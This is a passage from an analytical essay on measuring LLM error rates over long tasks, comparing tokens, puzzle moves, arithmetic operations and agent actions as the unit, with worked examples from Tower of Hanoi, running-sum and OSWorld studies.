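A separate line of research looks for decisions in the model's own uncertainty. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens:

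H = −Σ p_j · log(p_j)

Here p_j is the probability the model gives to the jth possible next token. The entropy H is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens split it evenly. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while 20% were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The low-entropy tokens tended to finish a word or an expression.

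The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. For the larger Qwen3-32B, this beat training on all tokens by 7.7 points on the 2024 competition and 11.0 points on the 2025 one. Training on only the other 80% did much worse.

These results show where training helps, which isn't necessarily where errors happen. A model may be unsure between two words that both lead to a correct solution. When Wang, Yu and colleagues made the choice of forking tokens moderately more random, scores went up, which would be odd if each fork were mainly an opportunity to fail. The researchers also chose the 20% cut-off themselves, so it doesn't confirm or contradict the 5% to 10% above.

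Papers from 2026 find that a small number of tokens matter most, but they differ on which ones. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a base model with a stronger reasoning model and finds that most of their disagreement occurs at a few tokens, mostly early and where the base model is uncertain. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most common forking tokens were mathematical symbols such as "=" and "−" rather than connecting words, and 83% of forks on the 2024 competition came in or just after a key reasoning step. *Cliff Tokens* comes closest to what counting steps requires because it tracks the chance of success directly, but its method requires running the model many times to find the cliffs.

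### An example with 500 decisions

Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are decision points, and we want it to be right 90% of the time. If every token carries the same risk, the error rate must be 1 − 0.9^(1/10,000), or about 1 in 95,000 tokens. If only the decision points carry risk, it must be 1 − 0.9^(1/500), or about 1 in 4,750 decision points. Both rates describe the same performance, and the second is about twenty times higher only because there are a twentieth as many decision points as tokens.

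It also depends heavily on how often the other 9,500 tokens fail, so that rate needs a number, not just "close to zero". If they fail once in a million, the decisions can fail at most about once in 5,200. If they fail once in 100,000, the decisions can fail at most once in 48,000, because the ordinary tokens have used up nearly all of the permitted 10%.

Counting tokens and counting decisions give different predictions only if the share of tokens that are decisions changes with the length of the answer. In the table, the answer gets longer, the error rate per decision stays fixed, and ordinary tokens never introduce errors.

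| Growth in the number of decisions | Success at 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to tokens | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| With the square root of tokens | 90% | 72% | 35% |
| With the logarithm of tokens | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first row is also what LeCun's formula predicts. Nobody has measured which row is right, though this matters far more than whether the share of decisions is 5% or 20%.

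### Length as a choice

Even with a correct theory of decision points, one practical problem with counting tokens is that the count depends on the tokenizer and the writing style. LeCun's slides equate 10 trillion tokens with 7.5 trillion words in 2024, and 30 trillion tokens with 20 trillion words in 2025. A 1,000-word answer has 1,333 tokens at the first ratio and 1,500 at the second, so an error rate per token means something slightly different for the same answer. Token counts will differ much more between a model that writes long explanations and one that writes tersely.

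The second problem is worse, because a model can become more reliable by writing more. LeCun says in the interview that computation per token is constant, so an answer's total computation is proportional to its length. He meant this as a criticism, but it also means that a model can apply more computation to a hard problem by working through it in writing before answering. When Wang, Yu and colleagues raised the maximum response length from 20,000 to 29,000 tokens, their 32B model's score on the 2024 competition rose from 63.5 to 68.1. Sinha and colleagues also found a gain from written reasoning in a more controlled task.

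Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time in 1,000 tokens and 80% of the time in 5,000. Its implied error rate falls from 0.051% to 0.0045% per token, a factor of eleven, although its failures have only halved. Most of the apparent improvement comes from dividing by five times as many tokens. Dividing by the minimum number of tokens required would not be useful either, because the shortest correct answer to a competition problem is the number itself, which takes a few tokens at most however hard the problem is.

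Tokens are still the right unit for measuring price and computation, since developers usually charge by the token and computation grows with the number of tokens. Researchers who test agents on cyberattacks also set budgets in tokens. Tokens also measure a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* puts this at around 100,000 tokens or more for modern models. A model can fail a long task by running out of room in its window, but models went wrong on the repetitive tasks in that study long before the window was full.

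## Counting moves in the Tower of Hanoi

Unlike prose, a puzzle has rules that define a step, and a simulator can check each one. The Tower of Hanoi is the clearest example. In it, n disks of different sizes start stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. The player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the smaller disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

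An experimenter can also work out where every disk should be before any given move, so they can test a model on move 700,000 without having it play the previous 699,999. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out that River Crossing, another puzzle described below, has no single formula for its length, because the length depends on both the number of people and the size of the boat.

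### Where the first error falls

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested leading reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Checkers Jumping, two sets of n checkers swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Blocks World involves restacking blocks.

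A model had to write its whole list of moves in one answer. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played the moves, recorded the first illegal one, and checked whether the puzzle ended in the right position.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The table shows roughly where the first illegal move came. Its last column gives the constant error rate per move at which half of all runs would have failed by that point.

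| Puzzle | Moves required | First illegal move | Implied error rate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | About 40 to 50 | 1.4% to 1.7% |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | About 100 | 0.7% |
| Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | Below 50 | Above 1.4% |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | About 4 | 16% |

By this rough estimate, a River Crossing move was more than twenty times as likely to go wrong as a move in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. An analyst who pooled the puzzles and counted moves would be averaging over moves with very different error rates.

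Moves aren't quite equivalent within the Tower of Hanoi either. An error rate of 0.7% per move would give about 81% success on five disks, well short of nearly perfect. The error rate also seems to rise, fall and rise again as disks are added, although these are approximate readings from a modest number of runs.

Shojaee and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as a collapse. The fall looks abrupt partly because they plot accuracy against the number of disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which implies an error rate of 0.67% per move. If that rate were the same at every size, the model would solve seven disks 43% of the time, nine disks 3% of the time and ten disks 0.1% of the time. Each added disk roughly squares the success rate, so accuracy drops sharply even when the error rate per move is constant. The first error on ten disks came only a tenth of the way through,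 as a constant error rate of 0.7% predicts.

The errors don't seem to come mainly from unlucky random choices of tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, it failed completely at eight disks.

### Objections to the experiment

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so listing the moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. But the models failed with far fewer disks. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models rewrite the full list of moves at every stage, but withdrew this estimate when commenters showed that they don't. The revised comment argues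 that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the first illegal move usually comes long before the token limit, which is a good answer to the claim that models ran out of tokens. Other experiments support this reply. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer was cut off under a 30,000-token budget, and concludes that the budget wasn't the main limit on performance.

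*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the point more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most of these runs, the pair made no illegal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing. If only illegal moves count as errors, these failed runs had an error rate of zero per move. To predict success, the error rate must also include legal moves in the wrong direction.

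Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three, and the original paper had scored models as failing on these impossible versions. Shojaee and colleagues removed those versions. They maintain that the finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

But those failures don't show that River Crossing moves are hard in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version needs nearly 200 crossings, but they are easy. Two pairs row over, one pair brings the boat back, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions. So the number of moves can be a poor guide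 to difficulty even within one puzzle.

Lawsen makes a similar point about the Tower of Hanoi, where there is very little to decide. Most positions allow two or three legal moves, but a simple rule always gives the right one. Blocks World has shorter solutions but harder choices. Shojaee and colleagues accept that the number of moves doesn't explain differences between puzzles, and suggest that models may have seen few River Crossing examples in training. They say they use length mostly to follow a model's behaviour within each puzzle.

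The number of moves a model must make also depends on what it is allowed to do. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Such a program prints 32,767 moves, but the model makes none of them itself. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves, and that a program would show nothing about this. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but for an agent with a programming tool, the number of moves would hardly matter.

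### One call for each move

Five months later, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, and made a separate call for each of the 1,048,575 moves.

Each call received the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't move it. The model had to write its move and the resulting position, which ordinary software passed to the next call.

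Before paying for the full run, the researchers measured the error rate by picking moves at random, giving the model the correct position before each one, and counting wrong answers. Each model's error rate stayed stable as they added disks. They describe typical rates as on the order of one in a thousand, at least for answers of ordinary length. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same sample of 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times.

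An error rate of one in a thousand is still hopeless for a million moves, since 0.999^1,048,575 is about 10^-456. The researchers therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.999, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and gives a 99.9% chance. The researchers chose a lead of three, and the system made no mistakes.

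The formula assumes that every move is equally risky, which wasn't quite true. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. The researchers reduced the number of such moves by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one.

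If one of the million moves is unusually hard, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. If the model gives the same wrong answer for that move more than half the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

### Several moves in one call

Meyerson and colleagues also calculate what would happen if each call handled m moves instead of one. If generating one move costs c and the move is correct with probability p, then a call costs c·m and, under the multiplicative model, gets all its moves right with probability p^m.

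Long answers can go wrong in many ways, so most wrong answers will never appear twice. The paper assumes that only one wrong answer competes seriously with the correct one, and that it differs in a single move. It appears with probability (1 − p)·p^(m−1). Together, the two competitors account for

p^m + (1 − p)·p^(m−1) = p^(m−1)

of all answers, and the rest are wasted. The system must therefore pay for 1/p^(m−1) answers to get one useful vote. It needs about k/(2p − 1) useful votes for each of the s/m blocks, which gives

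total cost ≈ c·s·k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

If p = 0.999 and the required lead is three votes, then with one move per call p^(m−1) is 1, and the total cost is 3 × 1,048,575 / 0.998, or about 3.15 million times the cost of generating one move. With 1,000 moves per call, p^999 is 0.368, so nearly two thirds of the answers are wasted and the total rises to 8.6 million times the cost of generating one move. With 10,000 moves per call, the total would be about 22,000 times as high as with one move per call.

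(The paper lets k fall as blocks get longer, because there are fewer votes to win. With 1,000 moves per call, a lead of two would then be enough and the cost would be 5.7 million. That saving depends on assuming one serious wrong answer per block, although a block of 1,000 moves has at least 1,000 places to go wrong. The paper acknowledges that its assumption favours long blocks.)

The cost grows exponentially with m, but slowly at first at this error rate. Calls of 100 moves would cost only 10% more than calls of one move, so the formula alone gives little reason to limit each call to one move. The stronger reason is Meyerson and colleagues' argument, elsewhere in the paper, that models become less reliable as their own earlier output accumulates in their context. The formula leaves this out because it treats p as the same however many moves a call handles.

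Raju and Netrapalli provide some evidence for this. They asked three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, all in one answer, so short and long tasks were beginnings of the same puzzle. Zhao recommends a similar design for telling whether the hazard changes during a task. They gave the models a rule for which disk to move each time and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell for long lists, following a curve that starts nearly flat, close to 100%. A constant error rate would not produce this flat stretch. Across their tasks, a constant, independent error rate per token of output fitted poorly. Counting moves instead of tokens wouldn't improve the fit if every move takes about the same number of tokens.

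### How the error rate became stable

The million-move run is good evidence that an error rate per move can stay constant over a very long task, but weaker evidence that the move is a natural unit of difficulty, because the researchers made every move nearly the same job. A call near the end of the puzzle receives the same instructions and a position of the same size as a call at the start, with no record of the moves in between.

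Neither supplying a strategy nor using short calls seems to have been enough by itself. Shojaee and colleagues supplied a strategy but asked for the whole solution at once, and accuracy fell at about the same puzzle size as it had without the strategy. Their strategy was a recursive procedure, which requires the model to keep track of unfinished subtasks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used short calls, but their starting prompts gave the rules and no strategy. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the error rate per move depends on the conditions under which the model makes the move.

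Meyerson and colleagues state that they take the definition of a step as given. They say informally that a step must be small enough for the model to have a good chance of finding the right answer, with no wrong answer more likely. By that standard, what counts as one step depends on the model and the prompt as well as the task. They also ran a preliminary experiment on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, a much smaller task than the 20-disk puzzle, in which models proposed their own ways of dividing the problem and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

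Voting can fail when some moves are much harder than others. *LEAD* later applied single-move calls to both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. For o4-mini, the error rate on Hanoi moves was at most 8% in puzzles of up to 12 disks, which voting can handle. In Checkers Jumping, where errors cluster on a few hard moves, voting gave a success rate of 76% with 11 checkers on each side and 16% with 12, although the number of moves only rose from 143 to 168.

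*LEAD* addressed this by making the unit larger at the difficult points. When the votes on a move disagreed, the system asked the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before, and used those longer answers to vote on the current move. Success with 12 checkers on each side rose from 16% to 56%. Planning ahead slightly increased o4-mini's errors on easy moves but reduced them on the hardest ones, probably because the model can notice when a bad move leads to a contradiction a few moves later. GPT-5.2 also did better on the larger checkers puzzles when it could write any number of moves per call than when it was limited to one.

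## Counting operations and turns in a running-sum experiment

The Tower of Hanoi studies asked for different numbers of moves per call, but they also used different models and prompts. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of operations per turn within a single experiment. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a random whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives K words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. One lookup and addition is an operation (the paper calls it a step), so a run of T turns contains K × T operations. The model doesn't need a plan or outside knowledge, because it is given the words to look up and the dictionary stays in the prompt.

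### Three scores for one run

Sinha and colleagues define three measures of accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of operations that correctly update the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy applies the same rule to whole turns. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given point.

The invented run below has two words per turn, and the model writes a total after each word. Its only mistake is adding 7 to 37 and getting 45.

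| Turn | Words and values | Correct totals | Model's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river 12, stone −5 | 12, 7 | 12, 7 |
| 2 | cloud 30, chair 7 | 37, 44 | 37, 45 |
| 3 | bread −20, light 9 | 24, 33 | 25, 34 |
| 4 | grass 14, plant −3 | 47, 44 | 48, 45 |

Averaged along the run, step accuracy is 7 out of 8 and turn accuracy is 3 out of 4. Task accuracy is zero from the fourth operation onwards. (The paper instead averages across many runs at each point.) If the model reports only one total per turn, as it normally does in this experiment, step accuracy is directly observable only when K is 1.

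Scoring against the previous total separates new mistakes from inherited ones, which can greatly change the measured error rate. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, studied a similar task in which each result feeds into later ones, and limited how many earlier results the model could see. One 64-step run had 45 wrong results. In 19 of them the model lacked a number it needed, and in the other 26 it correctly processed a number that was already wrong. The error rate is therefore 70% against the true answers, 30% excluding inherited errors, and zero counting only mistakes in calculation.

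### The same operations in larger or smaller turns

To test the effect of granularity, Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of operations and varied K. If every operation carries the same risk of error regardless of grouping, the formula for merging steps gives the same accuracy at every K. If every turn carries the same risk regardless of its size, accuracy rises with K because there are fewer turns. The table shows both predictions for 100 operations and an error rate of 0.5%.

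| Operations per turn (K) | Turns | Success if each operation carries the risk | Success if each turn carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 25 | 61% | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 61% | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 61% | 99.5% |

The effect of K on accuracy differed between models. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, as the last column predicts. Gemma3 12B did best with very small or very large turns and failed badly in between. A fixed risk per operation combined with a fixed risk per turn can't produce Gemma3 12B's pattern, because accuracy would still rise with K.

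Sinha and colleagues suggest that Gemma3 12B does poorly when turns are both numerous and complex. The model may also have filled its context window. When the researchers had Gemma models write out their reasoning, they kept the reasoning from every turn in context, and Gemma3 12B did fill its window in a separate test with ten words per turn. In the fixed-total experiment, it was most accurate at the two extremes of K, where it also wrote the fewest tokens.

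Qwen3 32B also wrote more tokens when the work was split into more turns. Accuracy therefore tended to be lower where either model wrote more, as we would expect if each token carried a constant risk of error. But a model may also write more because it is struggling, so this is weak evidence for counting tokens. No single K was best for every model, so an evaluator's choice of turn size can favour one model over another.

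The formula for merging steps is even less accurate when models can't write out their reasoning. When given one word per turn, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Under the formula, if a one-word turn fails 1% of the time, a two-word turn should fail about 2% of the time. Without written reasoning, all of these models failed at two words per turn. Some of this was due to formatting, because Qwen3 models often wrote the sum inside the answer field, which the rules forbade.

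*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports a similar result in a task with no arithmetic. The model receives a table of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk" and has to keep track of the current state. Accuracy collapsed when each turn contained two actions instead of one, and largely recovered when the model could reason in writing.

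A likely reason is that the first operation in a turn starts from a total or state already in the text, while the second starts from one that the model has computed but not written down. Written reasoning puts that intermediate result into the text, which makes the second operation more like the first.

Even single operations can differ in difficulty. Samiei and colleagues compared two rule tables with 80 rules each. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still 100% accurate after 50 steps with 40 states and 2 actions, but only about 50% accurate with 2 states and 40 actions. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. The true gap may be larger, because a model guessing between two states would be right half the time.

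### Why later turns go wrong more often

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3 32B performed best among the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, yet its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. At a constant 1% error rate, task accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Turn accuracy also fell as the run went on, so first-turn accuracy was a poor predictor of later accuracy.

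Dividing the operation further, into lookup and addition, doesn't show where models fail. Sinha and colleagues tested each separately, with no total to maintain, and models were nearly perfect at both. Multiplying those success rates would predict nearly perfect accuracy on the whole operation. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to maintain the total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Much of the difficulty seems to come from maintaining the total while doing something else, which neither separate test includes.

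Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of each step separately within the same run. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. In 20 runs it never got the counter wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

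That rise came partly from the design of the task. A code can't reappear after 300 records until at least 300 records have gone by, so the hardest repeats all came late. At the shorter distances that occurred in both halves, the model didn't miss more repeats in the second half. But it wrongly flagged 39 new codes as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. A step in the second half was therefore harder than a step in the first, although the instructions were identical.

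The counter had been perfect, but it also became unreliable when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model then got the counter wrong at some point in every run.

### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for falling turn accuracy. Models might perform worse as the context grows, or they might make more mistakes when the context contains their earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

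Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' own reasoning, with an error rate of 8.9% after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one. Hard steps may come in clusters, which could also explain this difference. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of self-conditioning than the results from injected errors, which rule out that explanation.

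Self-conditioning has limited importance for the multiplicative model because task accuracy counts a run as failed from the first mistake onwards. Before that mistake, the history contains only correct answers, and self-conditioning after it can't lower task accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* makes the same point about its own survival bound, which uses only error rates after a correct history. Predicting the length of an error-free run therefore requires the hazard given a history with no mistakes. Turn accuracy also includes turns from runs that have already gone wrong, so a hazard estimated from it will usually be too high.

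Self-conditioning matters when an agent can recover from a mistake or earn partial credit. Sinha and colleagues judged that roughly 20% to 48% of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

A model can also carry an old mistake forward without making new ones. When Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the counter was 10 too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. By Sinha and colleagues' definitions, the model would have perfect step accuracy after the alteration but zero task accuracy. Repeating the correct count before each message fixed the counter within two steps.

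### Thinking and edited histories

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the history was wrong. Errors in the history still affected ordinary Gemma3 models when they were asked to reason step by step.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in its context. Alternatively, the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may treat each turn independently. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns also helped, which fits the stable error rate that *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* found with single-move calls. Telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, because the checking used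 up context and introduced new mistakes.

Deleting or correcting the history works in the running-sum task partly because the total exists nowhere else, so correcting the last answer puts the task back on course. If an agent has booked the wrong venue, editing its history doesn't undo the booking. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had entered a wrong value into a plan, edited their records and let another model continue. When the record falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, the second model got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when it saw the original record. With an honest note about the mistake, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful content.

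### Thousands of operations in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave leading models of mid-2025 all the words at once and searched for the largest number of words, K, for which each model returned the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, could handle over 100. The table converts the results for four other thinking models into error rates per operation, using 1 − 0.8^(1/K) and assuming that every operation is equally likely to fail.

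| Model | Operations in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per operation | Error rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% | 20% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 20% |

The models have the same error rate per turn because the search was designed to find the K that produces that rate. GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per operation as Claude 4 Sonnet.

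These rates are less exact than they look because the researchers ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times. For example, 40 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. For GPT-5, that range implies an error rate between 0.005% and 0.018% per operation.

It is also doubtful that 2,176 operations are 2,176 sequential steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a language model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel. The number of layers this requires doesn't grow with the length of the list. A model trained to do this might handle a list of any reasonable length in something like one step. This doubt doesn't apply to the multi-turn experiments, because there the model receives each new word only after answering the previous turn.

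To address the problem, the researchers replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices and asked for their product, which theorists generally believe can't be computed in a fixed number of layers. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models could multiply considerably more with it. But multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so failing at two matrices isn't comparable to failing at two words.

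The test is also only a partial answer, because the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 2,176 matrices needs 12 rounds this way, rather than 2,176 steps in sequence. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a fixed number of layers would not be enough for ever longer lists.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used a task with no such shortcut, which was to run MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 has 64 rounds, each of which scrambles four numbers from the round before. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls to complete it. In the basic version, ordinary software did the arithmetic, while the model had to call the tools in order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next.

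Through one provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. That implies an error rate of 0.25% per tool call or 0.75% per round. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint. If they all count as failures, the error rate rises to 0.8% per call or 2.5% per round, though some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Including these 71 runs raises the error rate about as much as measuring it per round instead of per call.

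Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, although the same deletion may protect thinking models in the running-sum task. Putting the reasoning in the visible messages didn't help, so the effect may depend on the format this model learned to reason in.

Some mistakes also came in blocks. In seven long runs the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of these runs succeeded. An analyst could count each jump as one mistake, as eight missed rounds, or as 24 missed tool calls.

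## Counting tool calls and environment actions

Pai and Xian knew in advance that their MD5 task would take 196 tool calls because they had designed the tools and told the model what order to use them in. An agent that fixes a bug or books a flight chooses its own actions, so counting them requires a log.

What counts as one entry in the log depends on the kind of agent. A web agent's log lists actions such as clicking a button, typing into a field or opening an address. A coding agent's log lists searches, file reads, edits and test runs, each with the computer's response. Desktop agents work at a lower level. In OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual computer, the agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements, clicks, scrolls and keyboard events. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a run ends when the benchmark signals completion,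 something crashes, or the agent reaches a fixed step limit.

### One script or fifty calls

An agent that has to find the cheapest of 50 products makes 50 tool calls if its only tool looks up one price at a time. If it can instead write a program that loops over the products, it makes one call. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time either way, its implied error rate is 0.2% per call with the lookup tool and 10% per call with the program. Similarly, a single "fill in form" action can replace twenty keystrokes.

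*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) measured this effect on 17 models. The models attempted tasks that needed several tools, by writing Python code or by requesting tools in one of two fixed formats. Code needed fewer turns for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, gpt-4-1106-preview, took 2.1 fewer turns on average with code than with the next best format, and its success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher.

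Some of the reduction in turns comes from the way runs ended. A run stopped when the model submitted a correct solution or reached ten turns, so every failure counted as ten turns and the average depended partly on the success rate. If the additional successes took five turns each, they alone would lower the average by about one turn.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it counts the same solutions in two ways. Two computer science students worked out a short solution to each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and checked it by carrying it out. The first count treats every action as a separate step, while the second combines into one step any actions that a user could perform from the same view of the screen, such as clicking a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column.

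| Application | Single actions per task | Groups per task | Actions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The average Writer task is longer than the average Chrome task when counted in single actions but shorter when counted in groups. Actions in a browser often open a new page, so a user can do less from each view. An agent with a constant error rate of 5% per action would complete a Writer task of average length 68% of the time and a Chrome task 74% of the time. With a constant error rate of 10% per group, it would complete the Writer task 71% of the time and the Chrome task 64% of the time. The choice of unit therefore changes which application appears harder,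 and no single conversion rate between actions and groups fits both applications.

The count also depends on how the agent sees the screen. Abhyankar and colleagues tested one desktop agent, Agent S2, on the same tasks with three forms of screen input. On a spreadsheet task, it took 14 steps with plain screenshots. With an added structured list of everything on the screen, it ran to its limit of 50 steps. When the screenshot also had labels on its buttons and fields, it took 10. On an image-editing task, the three counts were 49, 17 and 12. They tried only one task per application, so the direction of the effect may not generalize, but the differences are large for the same agent doing the same task.

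A single action can also take several model calls. GTA1, another desktop agent, can make 6 to 14 model calls for one click. It calls a planning model 4 to 12 times to propose actions, a second model once to choose among the proposals, and a third once to find the right spot on the screen.

A coding agent's step count depends partly on its harness. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. That ratio can't be used to convert counts between the two, because it doesn't hold across studies. When both harnesses ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found medians of 56 steps for SWE-agent and 60 for OpenHands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a study that translated the logs of five coding agents into a common set of action types. This makes it easier to compare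 what agents do, but the totals still aren't comparable if one harness does in a single action what another does in three.

### The fewest actions that could work

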